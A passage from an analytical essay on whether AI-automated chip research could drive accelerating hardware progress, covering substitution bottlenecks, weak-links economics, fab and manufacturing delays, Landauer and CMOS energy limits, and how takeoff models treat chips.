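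The software loop is thus at about 60% of the required strength. If the strengths add up as they do in the two-field model, AI could supply the missing 40% by doing about 8% of chip research at an r_H of 5, or about 20% at an r_H of 2. These figures are very rough because the 9% comes from engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, which may not reflect actual research progress.

### Chips for experiments

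The calculations so far leave out the computing that software researchers need for experiments. Ho and Whitfill point out that if computing makes up two-thirds of the research input and does not grow, adding AI researchers yields only a third of the measured returns. All of their estimates of r then fall below 1, including the one for language models, which drops from 1.89 to 0.63.

This weakens the software loop but makes chip research more valuable. Suppose r_S is 1, AI does all the thinking in software research, and a constant fraction of all computation goes to experiments. More efficient software then increases only the third of the research input that consists of AI labour. Better chips increase both the AI labour and the experiments:

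growth rate of S ∝ S^(1/3 − 1) × H^1

In the notation of the two-field model, β_S is now 2/3 and φ_S is 1. With an original β_H of 0.2, automation changes chip research's β_H to 0.2 − f_H and φ_H to f_H, so the condition is

2/3 × (0.2 − f_H) < 1 × f_H

which holds if f_H is above 8%. Adding a software loop of strength one-third to the chip loop in the usual way would have put the threshold at 13%. The actual threshold is lower because better chips also pay for more experiments.

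The 8% figure depends on how much compute those experiments need. Doubling the efficiency of an algorithm may allow twice as many experiments on the same chips, as Davidson and colleagues suggest, which would restore much of the software loop's strength. But the benefits of some improvements appear only in very large training runs. According to Tadepalli, one study credited a set of changes to AI algorithms from 2012 to 2023 with a nearly 7,000-fold efficiency gain, of which only about 2.6-fold was independent of scale. If experiments have to grow along with developers' biggest models, better chips would allow larger experiments but not many more of them, and software research would speed up less than this calculation implies.

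## What if some chip research still needs people?

The thresholds for the chip loop assume that enough AI labour can make up for any shortage of human labour. In the 2026 model, Davidson and colleagues build in this assumption by setting θ, the elasticity of substitution between research tasks, to 1. Every doubling of AI labour then raises research input by the same percentage, even if only a handful of people are left to do the remaining tasks. If θ is below 1, each doubling raises research input by a smaller percentage than the one before, so a loop that starts above the threshold can later drop below it.

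For example, suppose a restaurant meal takes an hour of chopping followed by an hour of frying. A machine that chops twice as fast cuts the total from 120 minutes to 90. One that chops 100 times as fast cuts it to just under 61 minutes, and doubling its speed again saves only 18 seconds. However fast the machine chops, the meal still needs an hour of frying. This kitchen has a θ of 0.5. If θ were 1, each doubling of chopping speed would raise the kitchen's output by 41%. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes the case where θ is below 1 as a "hard bottleneck".

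### How extra AI labour loses its effect

The 2026 model measures this effect with η (eta), the percentage by which research input rises when AI labour rises by 1%:

η = 1/(1 + x^(1/θ) × (C/L)^((1−θ)/θ))

Here x is the number of tasks people still do divided by the number AI does, and C/L is the ratio of AI labour to human labour. When θ is 1, the factor with C/L drops out and η is 1/(1+x), which is AI's share of the tasks. When θ is below 1, η replaces that share, and the chip loop accelerates only if η × r is above 1.

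Suppose θ is 0.5 and AI does half the tasks, so x is 1. The formula for η becomes 1/(1 + C/L). When AI labour equals human labour, η is 0.5. When AI labour is 100 times human labour, η is about 0.01, and doubling AI labour has almost no effect on research.

With r at 5, the loop accelerates only while η is above 0.2, so it stops accelerating once C/L passes 4. With r at 2, it stops accelerating as soon as AI labour outgrows human labour. If AI and human labour started out equal and software were frozen, chips would have to improve only fourfold for the ratio to reach 4. If software also kept improving sixfold a year, AI labour would quadruple in about eight months.

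### Can automation keep pace?

Davidson and colleagues reply that AI would go on to automate more than half the tasks. As it does, x falls, which raises η again. Their original result holds if x shrinks at least (1−θ) times as fast as C/L grows.

With θ at 0.5, x has to shrink half as fast as C/L grows. When C/L doubles from 1 to 2, x must fall by a factor of √2, from 1 to 0.71. AI's share of the tasks rises from 50% to 59%, and η stays at 0.5. After ten doublings, AI would have to do 97% of the tasks.

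That much is needed to hold η steady, but the loop can keep accelerating with somewhat less, because η only has to stay above 1/r. The table shows the smallest share of chip research that AI must do when r is 5.

| θ | AI labour equals human labour | 100 times as much AI labour | 10,000 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 0.8 | 25% | 45% | 68% |
| 0.67 | 28% | 65% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 83% | 98% |
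| 0.3 | 40% | 94% | 99.8% |

θ makes fairly little difference at the start. It matters much more once AI labour is plentiful, which is also when the loop is supposed to be strongest.

The Full Takeoff Model would pass this test easily. In Davidson's best guess, a 10,000-fold increase in effective training compute takes AI from 20% of cognitive tasks to all of them. If AI labour also grew 10,000-fold in that time and θ were 0.67, AI would need to reach only 84% to hold η steady. But the best guess rests on weak evidence, such as how the abilities of language models have grown with compute, and it concerns cognitive work in general, so chip engineering could lag behind.

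### The case for weak links

The Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026) make the most detailed case that automation will be too slow. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, they treat tasks as "weak links", meaning that the scarcest task limits total output. Charles Jones also introduced the idea production function that the takeoff models rely on, so the dispute is mainly about substitution and the pace of automation.

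They assume θ is 0.3 for the whole economy, and support this with estimates of how easily firms substitute capital for labour. One review of many studies puts that elasticity at about 0.3, and two recent papers put it at 0.4–0.5 and 0.5–0.7. Jones and Tonetti argue that such estimates are upper limits on θ, because they include the extra flexibility firms gain by automating more tasks.

They also cite the share of US business income that goes to computers, which rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0%, although the amount of computing grew enormously. We would expect this if θ is below 1, because something that becomes abundant then earns a smaller share of income. With θ at 0.3, unlimited productivity in cognitive tasks that now earn a third of GDP would raise GDP by only 18%, if nothing else changed.

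Their historical estimates compare how quickly machines and people have improved at the tasks they do.

| | US private business, 1950–2023 | Computers and electronics, 1987–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth per year | 1.2% | 12.8% |
| Machines' lead over people, in percentage points of growth per year | At least 3.6 | At least 9.5 |
| Share of remaining human tasks that machines took over each year | 1.7% | 4.2% |
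| Productivity growth lost if automation had stopped in the first year | At least 87% | At least 20% |

The last row is their main evidence for weak links. In private business, better machines would have achieved little if firms had used them only for the tasks that machines already did in 1950. Most of the benefit came from using machines for more tasks. The loss from hypothetically freezing the set of tasks is smaller in computers and electronics, partly because the freeze there starts 37 years later.

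These data also give Davidson and colleagues some support. Capital's share of income is the equivalent of η for machines, since it measures how much output rises when firms have 1% more capital. In private business this share was 35% in 1950, 33% in 2000 and 42% in 2023. Machines improved much faster than people throughout, but their contribution did not shrink, because automation kept spreading. In computers and electronics, the share averaged 41% and ended at 46%.

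Automation might not keep up with AI, which is growing much faster than those machines improved. If AI labour doubles every year relative to human labour and θ is 0.5, x must fall by 29% a year to hold η steady. In computers and electronics, one of the two fastest-automating sectors in the study, machines took over only about 4% of the remaining human tasks each year. AI would have to spread through chip research several times faster than that. This is possible, since one AI system can learn many tasks while older machines usually did one, but we can't tell from the historical record whether it will happen.

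The record is shaky because it relies on ChatGPT to measure automation. Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT list the essential tasks in each sector and judge how automated each one was by a given year, which they call their "heroic measurement". If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT estimated, the machines' lead falls from 9.5 points to 2.0 in computers and electronics, and from 3.6 to 0.1 in private business.

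### What the weak-links model predicts

Jones and Tonetti then simulate the future, with automation speeding up both production and research. In the March 2026 version of their paper, if AI continues the pattern of private business since 1950, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. If the whole economy starts to behave like the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040 and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some tasks always need people.

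The computer-industry scenario starts slowly partly because machine productivity initially grows by about 10% a year, whereas AI software has recently been gaining efficiency about sixfold a year. The simulations also have no separate supply of AI researchers that could multiply within a few years. Low returns to research do not explain the slow start, since each doubling of research input eventually leads to about 3.3 doublings of machine productivity, which is within the range of estimates for chips.

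Coey (2026) argues in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that weak links are the main reason economists expect much less growth than AI developers do. Others question the timing. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, expecting automation to come sooner than Jones is willing to assume. The critics have a good case on timing, because a model fitted to the past pace of automation is a poor guide to AI that learns new tasks much faster. The model is a better guide to what happens if some tasks still need people.

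### If some tasks always need people

Suppose AI never learns to do a certain share of chip research, and the number of human researchers stays fixed. If θ is below 1, research input then has a ceiling, however much AI labour is added. Once research input nears that ceiling, progress slows as the remaining problems get harder. The chip loop therefore can't accelerate indefinitely, whatever the value of r.

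If some chip research still needs people, there is a limit to how much AI can raise research input, but that limit can be very high. The Full Takeoff Model includes a formula for it. Davidson's summary of the model, published in 2023 by the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy, works through a case where AI does half the tasks. People move to the other half, so each remaining task gets twice as much human labour, and research input doubles. Unlimited AI labour on the automated half can then multiply research input by up to four again, for a total of eight times the original. This assumes ρ is −0.5, Davidson's best guess, which corresponds to a θ of 0.67.

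| Share of tasks AI does | Ceiling if θ is 0.67 | Ceiling if θ is 0.5 | Ceiling if θ is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 times today's research input | 4 times | 2.7 times |
| 90% | 1,000 times | 100 times | 27 times |
| 99% | 1 million times | 10,000 times | 720 times |

In the middle case, AI does 90% of the tasks and research input can rise 100-fold. Once chips were a million times better, which is roughly as far as Forethought thinks physics allows, they would still be improving about six times as fast as today if λ is 1 and β is 0.2, or about twice as fast if λ is 0.4 and β is 0.08. A permanent need for people would end the acceleration in both cases, but chips could still make most of their remaining improvement at a faster pace than today's. If AI got stuck at half the tasks, with θ at 0.3, progress would have slowed by the time chips were a million times better, to about a sixth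 of today's pace with the first pair of values or half of it with the second.

The ceilings assume that people can switch to the remaining tasks as soon as AI takes over their old ones. Open Philanthropy lists this assumption among the model's limitations. It matters in chip research because an engineer who lays out circuits cannot immediately start running experiments with new materials. Without any switching, the ceiling at 50% automation and a θ of 0.67 would be four times today's input instead of eight.

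Davidson ranked seven important parameters by how much they matter, and the strength of the bottleneck from unautomated research tasks came sixth. The compute needed to train AI that can do all cognitive work came first. The bottleneck's low rank makes sense in a model where AI eventually does every cognitive task, because the bottleneck is then temporary. It would matter more if some tasks always needed people.

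### Equipment that neither people nor AI can replace

In the Full Takeoff Model, laboratories and test equipment perform a fixed share of the research tasks, which neither people nor AI can take over. Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AI with no additional equipment would speed up hardware research about 100-fold.

The *Takeoff speeds report* puts equipment at 30% of the input to hardware research. At that share, Davidson's guess of a 100-fold limit corresponds to an elasticity of nearly 0.8 between equipment and thinking. The economists Growiec, McAdam and Mućk independently estimate an elasticity of 0.7 to 0.8 between research equipment and research labour, using US patent applications from 1968 to 2019. With equipment at 30%, their range implies a limit of between 17 and about 120 times today's research input, so Davidson's guess is near the top.

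Growiec and colleagues also conclude that ideas have not become harder to find, and that researchers lack the equipment to find them. If the same is true of chip research, a shortage of laboratories explains some of the diminishing returns in the historical data. AI researchers alone would then achieve less than the usual estimates of r suggest, while AI researchers with more laboratories would achieve more. Their data cover only human researchers, across the whole economy, so their conclusions may not apply to chip firms staffed largely by AI.

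### Which tasks are likely to stay scarce?

Four kinds of work in chip research look hard to automate, for different reasons.

Firms developing a new manufacturing process have to run silicon through real machines, because simulations cannot fully predict how materials will behave. AI can plan these experiments and interpret the results, but more AI thinking does not increase the machine time available. The evidence for the size of this bottleneck is indirect, because the data behind the 30% figure in the *Takeoff speeds report* cover research in general. In those data, labour accounts for 65% to 90% of research costs, depending on how one classifies certain spending.

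**Tool installation.** Technicians assemble and adjust new equipment inside the fab. Jones and Tonetti cite Moravec's paradox, which says that machines tend to struggle with things people find easy, such as walking, seeing and handling objects. They expect people to keep some jobs for at least several decades, including rewiring a renovated building, which takes skills similar to those used in installing tools. This is an argument by analogy, and better robots could overturn it. Much tool installation is also done for chip production rather than research, and it holds back research mainly when engineers need a new kind of machine before they can test a new process. Davidson suggests counting physical labour of this kind as equipment, so AI does not take it over in the Full Takeoff Model.

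Yield is the share of chips on a silicon wafer that work. To raise it, engineers trace defects back through the many steps of the manufacturing process. Much of this is data analysis, which suits AI, though a person may still have to inspect a wafer or adjust a machine. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines already do more than 85% of the tasks in making computers and electronics, the highest share of any sector they studied. The estimate covers factory work and relies on ChatGPT's judgments, so it is weak evidence about research, but it suggests that work close to the production line is not especially hard to automate.

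Chip engineers pick up unwritten knowledge from senior colleagues, and Forethought expects this to delay automation. It could keep people involved in chip research for years, even if the work itself is purely mental. Firms can do more to remove this bottleneck than any other, by recording how their engineers work and training AI on the records. But they may hesitate to share these records with an outside AI developer, because the know-how is a large part of their advantage over competitors.

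Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. An AI that could choose good chip experiments would remove this weak link. Jones's broader claim, that growth speeds up a lot only after automation has removed the vast majority of weak links, is harder to dismiss. It implies that early progress on the easy tasks may be little help in predicting when the large gains will come.

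Physical work and machine time therefore look like the most durable limits, and they affect manufacturing processes more than chip design.

### How much do we know about θ in chip research?

The available values come from other settings and imply very different limits. The last column assumes that AI does all the thinking, equipment makes up 30% of research input, and the supply of equipment stays fixed.

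| Value of θ | Where it comes from | Most that unlimited AI could multiply research input |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Jones and Tonetti's assumption for the economy | 1.7 |
| 0.5 | Middle of the estimates for capital and labour | 3.3 |
| 0.67 | Davidson's best guess for tasks AI cannot yet do | 11 |
| 0.7–0.8 | Growiec and colleagues' estimate for research | 17 to 120 |

All of these values are below 1, so the 2026 model's assumption is too generous if AI's share of the tasks is fixed. The assumption is more reasonable while automation keeps spreading, because η can then hold steady even if θ is low.

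The estimate for research is the most relevant, since it at least measures how researchers use equipment. The value of 0.3 comes from the production of ordinary goods and services, where a shortage of one input is often harder to work around. A car factory that is short of engines cannot finish its cars, while a researcher who is short of machine time can run more simulations first and test only the most promising ideas. But a 100-fold increase in AI labour is far larger than any in the data, and the easy ways of saving machine time would run out.

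A θ of about 0.5 to 0.8 therefore seems reasonable for chip research, with a lower value for process development than for design. If r is 5 and there is 100 times as much AI labour as human labour, AI would then have to do 45% to 83% of the tasks to keep the loop accelerating, compared with 20% if θ were 1. If r is only 2, the range rises to 72% to 91%.

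## How do manufacturing delays and physical limits constrain the loop?

The oldest model of the chip loop contains no manufacturing delay. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, assumed that a fixed community of computer scientists halved the price of computing every four years. Once machines could do their work, better chips would buy more machine researchers, who would bring the next improvement sooner. Ord retells the argument with rounder numbers. If AI researchers keep Moore's Law going and run on the chips they improve, each doubling of chip speed also doubles the speed of the researchers. The first doubling takes two years, the second one year and the third half a year:

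2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

Infinitely many doublings fit into four years, but Solomonoff's own equations reach infinity at a date that depends on the budget. If each year's spending could initially buy machines equal to the whole human computer science community, that date is between four and five years away. It is about 11 years away with a tenth of that budget and about 21 with a hundredth. Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations had broken down, but still expected the research community to grow at least a hundredfold before that happened.

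In the notation of the idea production function, Ord's version has a λ of 1 and a β of 0, so chip research never gets harder. Raising β to 0.2, as the history of chips suggests, makes little difference. Each doubling then takes 57% as long as the one before, and the total time rises from 4 years to 4.7.

In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), the roboticist Hans Moravec looked for the weakest assumptions under which computing power would still become infinite in finite time. He found that it is enough for computing power to grow as the square of accumulated knowledge. If computing power grows in proportion to knowledge, the increase is only exponential.

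### Generation time

Solomonoff's sum comes to four years only because every part of the loop speeds up along with the chips. Ord calls the time needed to go once round a feedback loop its generation time, and proves that growth reaches infinity at a finite date only if both the generation times shrink fast enough to add up to a finite total and the technology keeps growing without limit from round to round.

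Suppose the rounds take 1, ½, ⅓ and ¼ of a year, and so on. These times shrink towards zero, but their sum grows without limit, so growth never reaches infinity at a finite date, however much each round adds. If the rounds instead take 1, ¼, 1/9 and 1/16 of a year, and so on, infinitely many fit into about 1.6 years. Growth then reaches infinity by that date, even if every round adds the same small amount.

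Chips take time to make, however fast their designers think. Suppose that each round still doubles the quality of chips but takes at least six months. The doublings in Solomonoff's example then take 2, 1, ½, ½, ½ years and so on. After four years, when chip quality in the original example becomes infinite, chips are 16 times as good as at the start. From the third doubling onwards, quality quadruples every year, which is very fast, but the growth is only exponential and quality stays finite.

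This result depends on each round bringing the same proportional gain, as well as on the six-month minimum. Suppose instead that AI researchers work throughout each half-year on the chips available at its start, and that the next chip includes everything they find. Under Solomonoff's assumption that research never gets harder, chips are about 24 times as good after four and a half years and about 480 times as good after five. The next round would take them far past any physical limit. Ord's theorem still holds, since the equations never reach infinity, but growth is much faster than exponential.

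So the delay matters most if there is a limit to how much one generation of chips can improve on the last, and there probably is. The 20-fold jump in the fifth year of this example would require engineers to skip all the intermediate designs without testing them in silicon. Trammell's point that some research steps cannot start until others finish also applies here. One doubling per round is a cautious assumption, but it is closer to how chip firms work than a 20-fold jump.

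Ord also finds it plausible that each round brings a fixed proportional gain. AI progress would then speed up while automation shortened the rounds, continue as a fast exponential once the rounds could get no shorter, and level off as the technology neared its limits.

### How long a better chip takes to arrive

The length of a round depends on what the researchers have improved. Ord's examples of feedback loops range from seconds, for an AI that rewrites the program controlling it, to decades, for a successor to extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, the method ASML's most advanced machines use to print circuits. Chip research is in the slower part of that range. Chen, Cong and colleagues observe in *AI+HW 2035* (2026) that AI changes over months and hardware over years, so designers have to plan chips for AI systems that do not exist yet.

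Once the design of an advanced processor is finished, manufacturing it on a silicon wafer usually takes around three months. If the first samples have faults, engineers correct the design and wait again. If AI cut the design work from years to weeks, each round from design to installation could take about six months, since a new design can often use the fab's existing equipment. That schedule would leave little time for testing, packaging and installation.

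A new manufacturing process takes longer. TSMC started volume production of its 5-nanometre process in 2020, its 3-nanometre process in late 2022 and its 2-nanometre process in late 2025, so successive generations have been two and a half to three years apart. Forethought expects that integrating a new technology into fabs will take months and that printing a stock of chips will take many more.

The new chips then have to replace or outnumber those already in data centres. *GATE* takes its 30% annual loss of capacity from a study of 18,688 graphics processors in Titan, a supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019. The processors lasted 2.8 years on average before failing, though replacements installed in 2017 lasted longer. If chips last five years on average and the stock is not growing, a better design takes about 3.5 years to have half its effect, compared with 2.3 years at a 30% annual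 loss.

The table compares these delays with what the two more recent takeoff models include.

| Stage | Rough time | *GATE* | Davidson and colleagues' 2026 model |
|---|---|---|---|
| From finished design to first silicon | 3 months or more | Ignored | Ignored |
| Moving a new process into a fab | Months, with 2.5 to 3 years between generations | Ignored | Ignored |
| Producing a stock of chips | Many months | Only as a higher price for fast expansion | Ignored |
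| Replacing half the installed chips | 2 to 3.5 years if the stock is not growing | Included | Included in the growth of the stock |
| Building a fab | 1.6 to 2.2 years | Only as a higher price for fast expansion | Ignored |

Both models include the time it takes for old chips to wear out, but not the time it takes to produce new ones. The Full Takeoff Model leaves out both delays. These omissions probably make the chip loop start too quickly in all three models.

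Adding a fixed delay to these models would slow a loop already above the threshold for acceleration, and slow it more as the doublings became shorter. It would not change the thresholds themselves, just as the lag in replacing old chips does not.

The stages also overlap. A chip designer starts on the next processor long before the current one ships, so a firm can release a product every year even if each takes several years to develop. Overlap shortens the wait between products but not the time a full loop takes. An AI that runs on this year's chips can only help with designs that are still unfinished, and chips that use its ideas reach data centres several years later.

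Building a fab takes an estimated 1.6 to 2.2 years, based on 635 construction projects between 1990 and 2020, and the time varied by region. New fabs matter for chip research when a new process does not fit into an existing building, or when demand for the better chips exceeds what existing fabs can produce.

A shortage of skilled people could also slow the expansion. Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt, in *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, conclude that this makes manufacturing capacity alone unlikely to bring the world's cumulative computation above 10^36 FLOP by 2034. Davidson's best guess was that full automation would require 10^36 effective FLOP in a single training run, so better software would have to supply much of the difference. AI that could do some of the skilled work would loosen the limit on manufacturing, although much of that limit is physical.

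### Would AI shorten the delays?

Forethought expects the improvements with the shortest delays to come first. The more capable AI that results can then work on shortening the other delays, for instance by finding faster ways to build fabs. For a lower bound on doubling time, Forethought points to fruit flies, which can double their numbers in days, growing a new brain for each fly. It concludes that chip production might one day double in days too, but finds it hard to say whether chip technology could improve that fast.

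The fruit fly is weak evidence about chip production. Its brain cannot run arbitrary software, as Forethought acknowledges, and nobody knows how to grow a processor. Over the next decade or two, it matters more how far AI could shorten the months that a wafer spends in a fab. Wafers spend some of that time waiting between machines, which better scheduling or spare machines could reduce. The rest goes to deposition, etching, heating and printing, which take as long as the chemistry and equipment require.

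Ord expects every loop to have a minimum of this kind. He adds that the fastest loops affect only a small part of the technology, so they soon run out of improvements if nothing else changes. AI might therefore find most of the gains from better chip designs within a few years and then depend on new processes, which take longer. The average generation time could then rise even while AI was shortening every stage.

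### The least energy a computation can use

Manufacturing delays slow chip improvement, and physics limits how far it can go. The best-understood physical limit concerns energy and arises because ordinary logic gates discard information. As *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) explains, an AND gate that outputs 0 loses information about its inputs. The gate outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from any of three input pairs.

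In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat:

E ≥ kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.4 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature in kelvins. At 300 K, or 27°C, the minimum is about 3 × 10^−21 joules, so one joule is enough to erase at most about 3 × 10^20 bits.

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) converts this to FLOP. An operation that takes two 8-bit numbers and returns one erases at least 8 bits. Forethought allows a couple more for intermediate steps and rounds to 10. The limit is then 3 × 10^19 FLOP per joule. Current chips perform about 10^13, which leaves around 6.5 orders of magnitude (OOMs) for improvement, though Forethought usually gives the figure as about 6.

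Landauer's limit applies only to operations that erase information. In reversible computing, each gate keeps enough information to recover its inputs from its outputs, so in principle it could use less energy than the limit. Engineers would have to redesign chips substantially and include circuits that recover the energy stored in each transistor instead of losing it as heat. Forethought mentions the possibility without relying on it.

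### How much is left in today's technology

Nearly all processors today use a transistor technology called CMOS, and its limit is much closer. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated it by adding up the two main uses of energy in a chip:

energy per FLOP = (energy per switch × switches) + (capacitance per metre × length × wires × voltage²)

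The first range is for the energy used to switch transistors. A bit stored with only Landauer's minimum energy would be unreliable, so Ho and colleagues assume that each switch needs roughly 10 to 350 times that minimum. A very simple circuit for multiplying 4-bit numbers has about 300 transistors, of which perhaps a tenth switch in each operation. Allowing for control circuits, Ho and colleagues estimate 30 to 3,000 switches per operation.

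The second bracket is the energy for charging the wires that connect the transistors, which is now probably the larger share. Transistors have shrunk and each uses less energy, but a modern chip contains kilometres of wire, and the capacitance per centimetre has barely changed since 2007. Designers could still save energy by shortening the wires and lowering the voltage from about 0.7 volts, possibly to 0.1.

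Ho and colleagues randomly sampled values from these ranges and got a central estimate of 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit operations per joule. They assume that energy per operation rises with the square of the number of bits, so this is equivalent to about 3 × 10^14 16-bit operations per joule, or 207 times what Nvidia's H100 achieves. They summarise the uncertainty as room for a further 50- to 1,000-fold improvement, which is the source of Forethought's figure of about 2 OOMs for the current paradigm.

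The estimate is generous because it counts the wires inside the arithmetic unit, treating them as typical, but omits the energy needed to fetch data from memory chips. Ho and colleagues put the energy for fetching one bit at about 5 picojoules, more than 30 times what a whole 16-bit operation uses. An AI chip might therefore stop improving well before its arithmetic reaches the limit.

But the estimate by Ho and colleagues also excludes optical links, analog circuits, carbon nanotubes and designs that compute inside the memory, all of which chip researchers are already working on. Chen and colleagues recommend several of these, along with stacking memory directly on top of processors, and set a goal of making AI training and use 1,000 times as efficient within ten years. The goal is not a forecast, and it counts better AI models as well as better chips, but it shows that many specialists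 think hardware can improve past the limit of today's processors.

### From joules to dollars

The feedback loop depends on FLOP per dollar, whereas these limits apply to FLOP per joule. Ho and colleagues calculate that running an H100 at full power for five years costs about $3,000 in electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with about $30,000 for the chip. Since electricity is only about a tenth of the total cost, cheaper manufacturing could raise FLOP per dollar a good deal without any gain in energy efficiency.

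If chips were free, the electricity bill would stay the same, so FLOP per dollar could rise only about 11-fold. Together with the 207-fold improvement in energy efficiency, this limits the total gain from today's technology to about 2,200-fold, or 3.3 OOMs. Electricity at one cent per kilowatt-hour would add another OOM.

This is close to the ceiling in *GATE*, which leaves 5 OOMs of room, or 4 if the starting point and the ceiling both refer to 16-bit numbers. That ceiling comes from the same estimate by Ho and colleagues, so it does not conflict with Forethought's 2 OOMs. *GATE* allows for cheaper chips and electricity, while Forethought counts only energy efficiency.

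The more useful figure depends on what limits the growth of AI. If developers are short of money, FLOP per dollar is the right measure, and today's technology has 3 to 4 OOMs left. If they are short of electricity, cheaper chips don't help much, and only the 2 OOMs in energy efficiency count.

### From orders of magnitude to years

An order of magnitude (OOM) is about 3.3 doublings. At the recent pace of one doubling every three years, chips would take about 20 years to improve by 2 OOMs (6.6 doublings) and about 60 years to improve by 6 OOMs (about 20 doublings). The table shows how long Solomonoff's example would take with different minimum doubling times.

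| Shortest possible doubling | Years to 2 OOMs | Years to 6 OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| No minimum | Just under 4 | 4 |
| 3 months | 4.4 | 7.7 |
| 6 months | 5.3 | 12 |
| 1 year | 7.6 | 21 |
| 2 years | 13 | 40 |

Requiring each doubling to take at least six months stretches the last 4 orders of magnitude from about two weeks, which no factory could manage, to almost seven years. This minimum delays reaching Landauer's limit by about eight years, but it delays exhausting today's technology by only 1.3 years, because the first three doublings take 3.5 years with or without it.

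Even the slower rows show fast progress by historical standards. With a one-year minimum, chips would improve as much in under eight years as they would in two decades at the current pace. These cases are still optimistic because they assume that AI does all the research, the work never gets harder and laboratories never run short of equipment.

### Slower progress before the ceiling

The table also assumes that chips improve at full speed until they reach a limit, then stop. Progress in real technologies usually slows first, as the sources of improvement run out one by one. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* expects transistors to stop shrinking when their key dimensions reach about 0.7 nanometres, or earlier. That is not much more than the spacing of silicon's repeating pattern of atoms. In a more pessimistic industry roadmap that Ho and colleagues cite, the distance between neighbouring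 transistor gates falls only from 48 to 38 nanometres by 2037. Engineers would then have to rely more on better designs, new materials and stacking.

*GATE* multiplies the rate of progress by a ceiling factor, which is the fraction of OOMs still left. In the six-month example with a ceiling 6 OOMs away, a doubling takes a year when half the OOMs are gone and three years when only one remains.

The same factor lowers the returns to research, in effect adding 1/ln M to β when chips can still become M times better. With a λ of 1 and an original β of 0.2, r is 3.7 when a million-fold improvement remains, 2.4 when a hundredfold remains and 1.6 when only tenfold remains. Under full automation, progress keeps accelerating as long as r is above 1, or above a higher threshold if laboratories and test equipment are fixed.

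The next table shows how much chips could improve before acceleration stopped. It uses the same four cases as the earlier comparison of automated chip research, with AI doing all the thinking.

| Case | Room left when acceleration stops | Improvement before that, starting with 200-fold room | Improvement before that, starting with million-fold room |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 1, no fixed equipment | 3.5-fold | 57-fold | 290,000-fold |
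| λ = 1, equipment 40% of input | 12-fold | 16-fold | 82,000-fold |
| λ = 0.4, no fixed equipment | 23-fold | 9-fold | 44,000-fold |
| λ = 0.4, equipment 40% of input | 520-fold | None | 1,900-fold |

A low ceiling can therefore prevent acceleration, even with a historical r of 5. In the last row, a loop with room for a 200-fold improvement slows down from the first doubling, even though AI does all the thinking. With room for a million-fold improvement, the same loop accelerates until chips are almost 2,000 times as good. The exact values depend on the shape of *GATE*'s slowdown, which Epoch AI assumed for convenience rather than measured. Progress could instead continue at nearly full speed until much closer to the limit, for example if each new technique arrived before the previous one was exhausted.

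The history of computing partly supports this. Solomonoff pointed out in 1985 that prices had kept falling only because transistors replaced vacuum tubes and integrated circuits replaced transistors. He could see enough new technologies coming for several more orders of magnitude of improvement, but admitted that expecting progress beyond that was faith based on past performance. Researchers now have candidates such as optical links and computing in memory, but a new kind of chip needs new tools and processes, and perhaps new fabs, which have the longest delays in the loop. If AI developers wait until today's chips stop improving before they invest in a replacement, they could face years of slow hardware progress, even with far more AI researchers than the field can use.

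## If software improves faster, does chip research still matter?

AI developers can keep improving software on the chips they already own while chip makers wait for silicon and new equipment. Several recent takeoff forecasts therefore leave out automated chip research. This omission does little harm over a year or two but can make longer forecasts misleading, especially if software research needs more and more computation for experiments.

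### The case for leaving chips out

AI will probably take over software research before chip research, and each round of software improvement also takes less time. Forethought estimates that training a new model takes about three months. At that rate, a developer could train ten to twelve models in succession during the two and a half to three years between TSMC's manufacturing generations. Fine-tuning a finished model is even faster. Even if AI took over both fields on the same day, software would probably improve first, because it could go through several rounds of improvement before the first AI-designed chips reached data centres.

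Software may also have more room to improve than chips. Forethought very roughly estimates that software could improve by 12 orders of magnitude (OOMs) and chips by 6. It assumes that the first AI to match top human experts takes about 10^29 FLOP to train, while a person learns with the equivalent of about 10^24. Matching the human brain's efficiency would therefore gain 5 OOMs, and Forethought guesses that software could gain another 7 beyond that.

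Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in AI capabilities in recent years. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), backslashN points out that most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP across all stages of training, though a reply there notes that the most capable models may have used more.

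The AI evaluator METR spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the acceleration. The speed-up could be from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. Readers cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges.

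### How recent forecasts treat computing growth

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published its AI 2027 scenario in April 2025. The takeoff forecast behind it starts with AI that can outperform a developer's best programmers. It estimates how long human researchers alone would need to reach each later milestone, then shortens those times to account for help from AI. In this forecast, the stock of computation never grows, so better chips cannot affect the result.

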